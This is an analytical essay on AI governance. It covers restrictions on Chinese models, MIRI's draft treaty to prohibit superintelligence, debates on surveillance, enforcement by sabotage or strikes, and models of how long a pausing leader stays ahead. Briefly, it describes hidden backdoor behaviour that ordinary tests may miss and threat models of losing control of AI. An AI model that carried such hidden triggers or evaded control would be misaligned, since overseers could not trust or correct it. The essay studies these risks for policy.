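A useful test of a government's motive is whether it would treat a domestic company the same way if its model had the same fault. The DeepSeek order is mainly about security. The location of the servers and the reach of Chinese law set DeepSeek apart from an American supplier, and they would matter even if AI never improved again. The order against Anthropic was also presented as a security measure, but Lin found little evidence that it was one, and the Pentagon's complaint was that the company had imposed too many limits.

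The proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models are harder to classify. If the danger is that anyone can download a model able to write cyberattacks, an equally capable American open-weight model would be just as dangerous, yet the committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative. The restrictions would also greatly benefit American developers by removing their cheapest competitors. Zhou Mi and Ma Jihua, the two commentators quoted in the Global Times, think Washington is defending a monopoly and doubt it could enforce a ban, because so many American companies benefit from Chinese models.

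Defenders reply that a model's origin affects its safety. American officials can ask an American developer to test a model and hold it back, and can take the developer to court afterwards, whereas a developer in Beijing answers to a government that may want a weakness left in. A developer could also train a model to behave differently in rare circumstances, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss this. Congress received a warning about Huawei in 2012 but acted only when removing its equipment had become slow and expensive, and defenders argue that waiting for proof of sabotage in AI models would repeat that delay.

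This is persuasive for government systems, power grids and banks, where a hidden fault could do great harm and other suppliers exist. It is less persuasive for a company that uses a Chinese model on its own servers to sort customer complaints. The committees also fear that American companies will become dependent on Chinese suppliers who later raise prices or cut them off, and in October Beijing proposed restricting exports of some advanced models. But neither Beijing nor Washington can delete weights that a company has already downloaded, so the company could keep running the model even if Beijing restricted exports.

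## The case for a global prohibition

A ban on one company leaves its competitors free to carry on, and allied controls leave rivals with whatever chips they can make, rent or smuggle. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone regard any such gap as fatal. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody knows how to make sure that a superintelligence would do what people want, so building one could end in human extinction.
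2. The harm would not stop at the border of the country that built it.
3. A limit that leaves one capable country free therefore only delays the danger.
4. So the limit has to cover every country, and somebody has to enforce it.

MIRI gives rough estimates for the third step. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

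The argument depends most on its first step, which is also the most disputed. MIRI thinks developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. But it says that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because no other industry is allowed to take risks on that scale. It cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

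A worldwide halt brings dangers of its own, so a 10% risk of extinction is not enough by itself to justify one. People who put the risk at 10% have to weigh each of those dangers against it, though they could accept almost any of them if they expected extinction by default.

### Who wants a prohibition

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". MIRI's draft agreement describes how such a prohibition might work.

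ControlAI, which drafted the British bill, campaigns for the same goal. Its *Superintelligent AI* likens the risk of extinction from AI to that from nuclear war and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Miotti (2026) argued for ControlAI's position in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* and urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

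The Future of Life Institute asks for measures that a government could adopt without a treaty. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, wants every country to introduce four of them at once:

- licences that require companies to guarantee a system is safe and controllable, both before they develop it and before they release it;
- liability for AI companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm;
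- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement;
- exclusion from the market of companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

Four days later, the institute's policy director repeated the demand to limit recursive self-improvement in response to a joint statement by heads of state (Brakel 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*).

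Aguirre's list depends on every government choosing to act. A government that followed it could close its own market to companies from a country that refused, but could do little else to stop them. Much of MIRI's draft is about how to deal with such a country.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI first published the draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. At first, only those two would sit on its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and could adjust the limits, subject to either country's veto.

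Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates any treaty with China. MIRI suggests copying an existing arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan admits international inspectors through a separate agreement without being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft limits the number of computing operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what the model will be able to do.

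| Operations in the training run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Free | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Banned |

Suppose a company wants to train a model on 200 H100 chips for ten days. By MIRI's calculation, 16 H100s would perform 10^22 operations in about 7.3 days under realistic but optimistic conditions. At the same rate, the company's run would come to:

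(200 × 10) ÷ (16 × 7.3) × 10^22 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

If the model were new, the company could go ahead with permission. It would have to give inspectors supervised access to its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would have to approve the run in writing. Using the same number of operations to improve a model the company already had would be illegal. Either way, the chips would have to be in a declared data centre because there are more than 16 of them.

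MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 training operations is low. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as many, and the Sanders-Casar pause begins only at 10^25. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded MIRI's ceiling. People could keep using them, but the tighter limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much. The technical body could also make exceptions for work it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

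Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they were, under their existing owners, but smaller clusters might have to move. Inspectors would monitor the chips with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun some of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. They could also require slow network cables between chips, which would prevent training but still allow finished models to run, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

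Finding the chips would be harder than monitoring them. MIRI thinks clusters of 100,000 H100s are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For clusters just over the limit of 16, governments would have to depend on sales records, informants and one another's honesty.

The draft also restricts research, since better methods would let people build more capable models with the same compute. The restrictions cover research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

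MIRI accepts that no government is ready for this and sketches a gradual route. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods before the full agreement took effect. The world would use the time to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and eventually build it.

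The hotline that the US and China agreed to in September would fit the early stages of this route. But the later stages depend on the kind of international supervision that Trump rejected at the UN the same month.

### Violators and hold-outs

Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacking member would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not annex territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

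A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. Before it left, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

These rules are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. An inspection of a suspected secret site requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft tries to make up for this with permanent monitoring at declared sites, protection for whistleblowers and each country's own spies.

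### When the ban would end

MIRI's proposed agreement has no end date and might last for decades. MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting restrictions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. MIRI also wants a globally monitored project to do the development.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that advocates of such agreements have paid little attention to how the agreements would end. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment and found none with specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. Most only have provisions for a dissatisfied member to leave.

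The members of an AI agreement would have to agree on its purpose if they hoped to resume development one day. A government that feared losing control of AI and one that feared mass unemployment could look at the same safety research and disagree about whether the danger had passed.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a limit by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately they track the danger, how much freedom they leave each country, how easily everyone can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed expiry date is very easy to verify, but companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts might judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its verdict.

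Finke therefore recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, so if a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. MIRI's 12-month notice period would instead give the remaining members time to make sure that the departing country cannot build anything dangerous. Governments would probably find Finke's terms easier to accept, but they could also abandon them more easily.

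In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario they call Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments take action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The terms in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* are very different from MIRI's. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, so no single company or country can dominate through secret methods. But anyone outside the agreement with enough chips could also use the published methods, which makes control of compute even more important. The plan also has countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase that echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, with computing hardware as the target. Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A*, the day after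 the launch, that the group still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

### Who would hold the power?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports serious efforts to restrain AI, including international ones. In a 2026 essay he also examines how such efforts could do more harm than good, and he worries most that they would concentrate power.

Within a country, a regulator can approve a product without making it, as the US aviation regulator does with planes. Carlsmith sees no neutral body that could do this for AI between rival countries. To judge whether a new American model was safe, international inspectors might need to know how it worked, and the US government would assume that anything they learned would reach the Chinese government. Governments could avoid this problem by merging their AI work into one project, or one country could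 become strong enough to impose limits on all the others. In both cases, whoever decided what was safe would also control the most powerful AI.

MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reason to prefer a ban as long as nobody builds superintelligence. The argument is weaker for the period after that, because the globally monitored project that MIRI suggests could also concentrate power in the way Carlsmith fears.

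Some critics predict that a worldwide pause would require a totalitarian world government. A commenter on the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* answers that people raised the same objection to controls on nuclear weapons, which mostly worked without a global dictatorship. But nuclear controls could remain fairly mild partly because the world could survive their failures, such as when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. By MIRI's own reasoning, its agreement could not be allowed to fail even once, so members would always have a reason to ask for more intrusive powers.

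Carlsmith also worries that democracies could lose their lead through restraint, leaving authoritarian governments with more power. MIRI admits that its agreement would mean giving up America's lead, but considers this a smaller risk than a race. People who fear permanent dictatorship nearly as much as extinction may disagree.

### Would the ban ever lift?

Under MIRI's rules, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely by vetoing any change. MIRI sees this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. But a government might also veto changes because the ban protected its advantage in another field.

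Carlsmith objects to very demanding conditions for lifting a ban, such as a formal proof of safety, because waiting is dangerous too. He assumes that an average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that the annual chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing control of AI by at least 0.1 percentage points, for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, or 1 percentage point, for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

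Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a halt would easily pass this test, but is less sure about later decades. His reasoning suits Finke's fixed period better than MIRI's open-ended ban, and it depends on researchers using the time well. Carlsmith would let them study alignment on real AI systems during a halt, with AI doing much of the work. MIRI doubts that early systems would be trustworthy or capable enough for that work.

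### Watching researchers

MIRI concedes that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but considers it unavoidable here. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments have controlled such specialised knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has automatically treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret, even when private citizens discover it. After the Cold War, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

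The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Nobody can make a bomb without uranium or plutonium, but MIRI accepts that a few researchers with ordinary computers might find an entirely new route to machine intelligence. Inspectors who watched only the 5,000 known specialists could miss such researchers. To look for them, governments would have to watch many more people, since MIRI thinks millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

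Carlsmith calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret research "extremely scary", much more so than monitoring chips. He thinks a government could deter most illegal research at home, but would struggle to confirm that a rival government was not sponsoring it. In the United States, limits on research and publication would also raise constitutional objections.

### Cheaper algorithms

If governments controlled chips but not research, better methods would gradually make the limits ineffective. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. The largest cluster that its draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the trend continued, the same chips could later reach the same capability in much less time.

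| Years of further progress | Time for 16 H100s to match a model that now takes 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| None | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months |
| 2 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 4 weeks |

One invention can also produce about two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

A halt would probably slow this trend, because researchers need large amounts of compute for their experiments. The technical body could also lower the limits as methods improved, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller machines, perhaps eventually including home computers. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could use compute controls to prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, but doubts that it could do so for decades. If he is right, a global halt could still give the world useful extra time, though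 possibly much less than MIRI thinks is needed.

Existing models make the problem harder. MIRI's draft focuses on training because models did not yet seem able to contribute much to AI research when MIRI wrote it. MIRI warns that more capable models would require more invasive controls. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an effective agreement might now have to monitor what people ask finished models to do as well as which models they train.

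### The use of force

Critics of a global ban fear that enforcing it could start a war. MIRI argues that an open threat of attack deters cheating and lets the agreement limit attacks that governments might make anyway. As examples of such attacks, it cites Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

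Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could lead to nuclear war, so a threat to strike is much more believable against a weaker hold-out. Milder penalties can also fail, as they did with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

The draft also gives attackers a lot of discretion. A member needs "credible evidence" to act, but the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. MIRI's precedents include the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, which followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with weapons inspectors. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over banned weapons that turned out not to exist.

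How much risk of war is acceptable in enforcing a ban depends on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. People who expect that outcome can consistently accept a substantial risk of war to prevent it, while those who think extinction unlikely would need much stronger evidence about a particular project before they supported an attack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that governments might restrain one another without a treaty. According to Carlsmith, they hope that the threat of sabotage by rivals, and sometimes actual sabotage, will deter countries from dangerous AI projects.

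This approach has a clear advantage over MIRI's because, as Carlsmith notes, it could grow out of existing rivalries without much central coordination, so a hold-out could not escape it by refusing to sign an agreement. Rivals would also not need to share technical secrets with an international body.

But Carlsmith considers it "dangerously unstable", partly because it works only while countries cannot defend their projects against sabotage. A country that moved its data centres underground and secured its networks could race ahead while still threatening everyone else. Without an agreement, governments would also have no shared rule about when a project was advanced enough to attack, so they might sabotage harmless research or act too late.

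The threat of sabotage could support a treaty. Carlsmith suggests that members could build their approved data centres in places that others could easily attack if the agreement collapsed. MIRI mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, though its draft does not require them. Either arrangement would let a government respond to cheating without waiting for a council to agree, but would also let a rival disable that government's own most valuable hardware.

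## How long a restrained leader stays ahead

In late 2026 the best published Chinese models were roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones. If the United States paused, China could take more or less time than that to draw level. A rival that relies on copying slows down as it runs out of things to copy, so it could take longer to catch up, while one that does most of its own research and is adding chips quickly could catch up sooner.

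### The gap in late 2026

Analysts usually measure the American lead by taking a Chinese model's test score and counting the days since an American model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this on 3 December with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

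The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For early 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. This is nearly the same comparison because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can finish. The lag in hacking skills is longer. The best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matches closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

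Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so the measured gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something new. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Two models also rarely have exactly the same score, so analysts measure the gap in different ways. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that they can count from the American model that scored just above the Chinese one or the one that scored just below, or fit smooth curves to both countries' results.

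The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every period by one set of tests, because tests go out of date. Once both countries' models score near the maximum on an old test, the gap on that test disappears, however much they differ on harder work. This is one reason to distrust gaps given as percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% in April, citing Stanford's AI Index, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. A 3% gap could also take a week or a year to close, depending on how fast scores on the test are rising.

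Even a single index can produce two estimates of the same lag. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found corresponded to a gap of 8 points, but Epoch AI also estimates that leading models gain 14 points a year over the long run, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Both figures can be right if the leading models had been improving faster than usual.

None of these measures covers unreleased models. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is longer than the measured one. The lead may also be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

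Even an exact figure for today's gap would not show how long a pause could last. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) say that governments need to know how the gap would change if the United States slowed down. That depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and similar routes.

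### How long a follower takes to catch up

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula in which the follower improves in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month. Diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader, closes a share δ of the remaining gap.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. From then on, the gap G shrinks by *a* + δG a month, so after *t* months it is:

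G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero. Let *u* = δG₀/a, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Setting G to zero gives e^(−δT\*) = 1/(1 + u), and the catch-up time is therefore:

T\* = ln(1 + u)/δ

To compare this with the lead that analysts measure, suppose the follower had been keeping pace before the halt. It was then advancing by *a* + δG₀ a month, so it was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by that lead leaves an expression that depends only on *u*:

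T\*/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1 and a six-month lead lasts six months. The ratio rises as the follower depends more on the leader. When *u* is about 3.9, meaning diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, the ratio reaches 2 and a six-month lead lasts twelve months.

In the table below, the gap at the halt is 100 points, and the follower initially closes 16.7 points a month. That rate would close the gap in six months if it held, but it falls over time because only 3.4 of those points come from the follower's own research and the rest shrink as the gap closes.

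| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Follower's speed (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

Gan took the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time as inputs from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. Nobody has measured the diffusion share directly. If the true catch-up time were eight months, the same formula would imply much less diffusion.

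The formula is still useful for other leads. If diffusion does supply 80% of China's progress, the three-month gap on the Artificial Analysis index would last about six months after a halt, and a seven-month gap would last about fourteen. MIRI's rough estimate for an American pause, about six months, is at the low end of this range.

Diffusion may also be less smooth than in the formula. A spy who stole a leading model's weights could close most of the gap in a day.

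### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader that slows down instead of halting may never lose its lead. Let it advance by ν a month. The gap now changes by ν − a − δG a month and settles at:

G\* = (ν − a)/δ

If ν is at least as large as *a*, this is never negative, so the follower never overtakes the leader. The leader only has to match the follower's own research, because diffusion stops when there is no gap. If ν is smaller than *a*, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of its development first.

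In the example above, the threshold is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the speed at which both countries were moving. If the leader goes at half speed, a follower that kept its old pace would draw level in twelve months, but in Gan's model the follower slows too and never catches up. The gap settles at about 37 points, which leaves the leader with a smaller safety margin. If the leader then had to halt, the follower would catch up in less than seven months, compared with twelve at the start.

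The threshold is lower still in Gan's full simulation, in which AI speeds up AI research and compute doubles every six months. The leader normally spends 50% of its compute on making models more capable, but it could keep its lead with about 0.86%, partly because Gan assumes that returns diminish steeply, so that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. The simulated follower is also weak. When both have equally capable models, its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. If the leader spends 0.5% of its compute on making models more capable and a quarter on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

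In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That could make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. The company could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's pace with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack considers limits on research only, so the United States could still run far more AI than China in its economy and armed forces.

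The nine-to-one ratio is higher than the five-to-one ratio Epoch AI found in its incomplete survey of early 2025. China could also pool its compute in one project while American compute stayed divided among companies. Parrack considers the American lead illusory as long as other countries can steal the technology, since the leading companies are not on course to secure their systems against a foreign government. Slowing down would give them time to do so.

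### What a pause does to the danger

A longer lead is only worth spending if the time makes AI safer. Gan simulates this for a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader takes 18 months. The chance of a catastrophe in any month is:

[h + k × speed] × e^(−S)

Here *h* is the danger from using models of the current capability, *k* is the danger from each further step in capability, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise as models improve, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. The follower faces the same dangers but learns about safety half as fast.

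Each row of the next table shows a different choice by the leader while the follower races. The first figure in each row is the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world if all danger ends when one country finishes. The second is the chance if the danger lasts until both finish.

| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first to finish | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
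| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Caps its own monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Spends 5% of compute on research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Spends 0.85% on research and 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |

In Gan's main results, shown in the middle column, a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 80% to 29%, and a mutual pause of the same length cuts it to 27%. Most of the improvement comes from the safety research. If the leader halts and only serves customers instead of doing this research, the risk is still 71% and the follower overtakes. The longest the leader can pause without losing its place is 12 months.

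This depends heavily on how much researchers can learn while models aren't improving. Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive at every level of capability, and that moving research compute to safety more than doubles the speed of learning. If today's models still have some of the limitations that Amodei saw in 2023 models, a pause now would achieve less than these figures suggest.

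### Rules that make the leader safer and the world less safe

Two of the rules in the table lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's risk. The first caps monthly risk by slowing development just enough to stay under the limit. The second requires researchers to use the model from a fixed number of months earlier, which is similar to Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days.

Without the follower, the cap would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the rule about older models would reduce it to 68%. With the follower racing, the world's risk rises from 80% to 97% under the cap and to 87% under the rule about older models. Both rules cause most of their delay late in the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous. The leader then spends longer at that stage while a less careful follower catches up. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of the total risk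 in a race without either rule, but 47 under the cap.

Fixed shares of compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole period, but they can be too strict. Cutting the leader's research from 5% of compute to 0.85% makes its own models safer, but takeoff then lasts almost four years, and 64 of the 67 points of risk come from the follower.

These results are a reason not to judge a domestic rule only by its effects at home. They don't show that Amodei's wait would be harmful, because Gan simulated particular settings of each rule, imposed them on one country and assumed that the other would not slow down at all.

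The warning also depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other country's. If the danger instead lasts until both countries finish, the cap makes almost no difference, and the rule about older models slightly lowers the world's risk. In that case, the strictest limit on research becomes the best option in the table, partly because it gives the follower time to learn about safety.

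### Slowing the follower

The leader can also stay ahead longer by holding the follower back. Chip controls mainly slow the follower's own research, while better security and measures against distillation reduce the diffusion of the leader's advances to the follower. If a six-month lead would last twelve months, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion makes it last about 0.6 months longer.

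Larger cuts add more time, though hardly enough for a pause of several years. In the full simulation, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. If the leader used the extra time to pause for longer, the risk would fall from 29% to 24%. Halving diffusion extends the catch-up time to 14.9 months and would cut the risk to 18%. Gan leaves out what security or chip controls would cost and whether a government could manage either, so the results don't prove that security is the better investment.

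Blocking diffusion has another drawback: if safety methods spread in the same way, it keeps them from the follower too. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% risk. This falls to 47% if the follower also adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. The leader would want to keep its training methods secret while sharing its safety methods, but many techniques are useful for both.

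### How far the results depend on the inputs

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader with no rival, and the lead and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement. To set the value of safety research, Gan used the project's estimate that strict regulation would cut the 75% to about 40%. Gan chose most of the other inputs.

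The share of progress that comes from diffusion is especially important for the length of a pause. Each follower below starts six months behind.

| Progress from diffusion at the halt | Own research speed compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% (Gan's main case) | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None, with equal compute | 100% | 4.4 months |

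In the last row, the follower catches up in less time than its original lag because it has more chips than the leader had at the same stage.

Parrack's figures suggest that Gan's main case is too generous to the leader. If an American company does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, the Chinese company works at about 53% of the American company's speed, not 13%. According to the table, it would catch up in roughly seven months. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because a company's speed also depends on its staff and methods. Even so, a government that planned a twelve-month pause based on Gan's main case would be taking a considerable risk.

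The pace of takeoff affects the danger more than it affects the lead. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 and the assumed catch-up time stays the same, the risk in a race is 87%. The best unilateral pause, which starts almost 15 months into takeoff, cuts that to 49%. A government that used up its lead too early would have none left when a pause was most valuable.

The benefit of a pause also shrinks if AI is less dangerous. If the leader's own risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a race would carry a 28% risk, so a pause could lower the risk by at most 28 points.

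Two conclusions are fairly well supported. A leader that halts stays ahead for only about 4 to 15 months in the cases above with a six-month lead, so a pause of several years needs the follower's cooperation. A leader that slows down but still outpaces the follower's own research can stay ahead much longer. The size of the safety benefit is far less certain. The same 12-month pause lowers the world's risk by 51 points under one of Gan's two assumptions about when the danger ends, and by 5 points under the other.

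### How rivalry erodes caution

In Gan's model, the follower behaves the same way whatever the leader does, and a close contest doesn't lead either country to cut corners. In an older model, from *Racing to the precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose, and if it isn't safe, everyone suffers a disaster.

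In this model, two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, the other's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so trying to win is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival holds back if the second amount is at least as large, which requires:

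s ≤ Δ/e

With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity to 0.5 raises that limit to 0.6, as doubling the lead would.

A pause reduces the leader's lead, Δ. By this reasoning, a leader that comes out of a twelve-month pause level with its rival would cut its precautions just as models were becoming most dangerous. Gan's 29% doesn't account for this, because the simulated leader returns to its planned safety work however close the follower is. The older model leaves out time and diffusion, so it can't be used to study what a team might learn during a pause.

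Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger, as can better information about who is ahead, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. This is a possible drawback of OpenAI and Anthropic publishing measurements of their models, although companies would struggle to agree on a shared limit without such measurements.

### The compute overhang

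A pause on training doesn't stop factories from making chips. If companies keep installing them during the pause, they build up computing capacity, which AI policy researchers call a compute overhang. AI development can then move faster after the pause than it did before, so developers make up some of the lost time.

The next table uses Gan's assumptions about compute growth to estimate the size of the effect for a leader that pauses at the start of the takeoff period and then resumes at full speed.

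| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause would delay the end of takeoff by only about five months. After a three-year pause, companies would make 18 months of advances in less than four months, with little time to test one model before building the next. Gan's formula probably understates that danger, because it bases the risk of building a stronger model on the size of the step and adds no risk if a company takes the step five times as fast.

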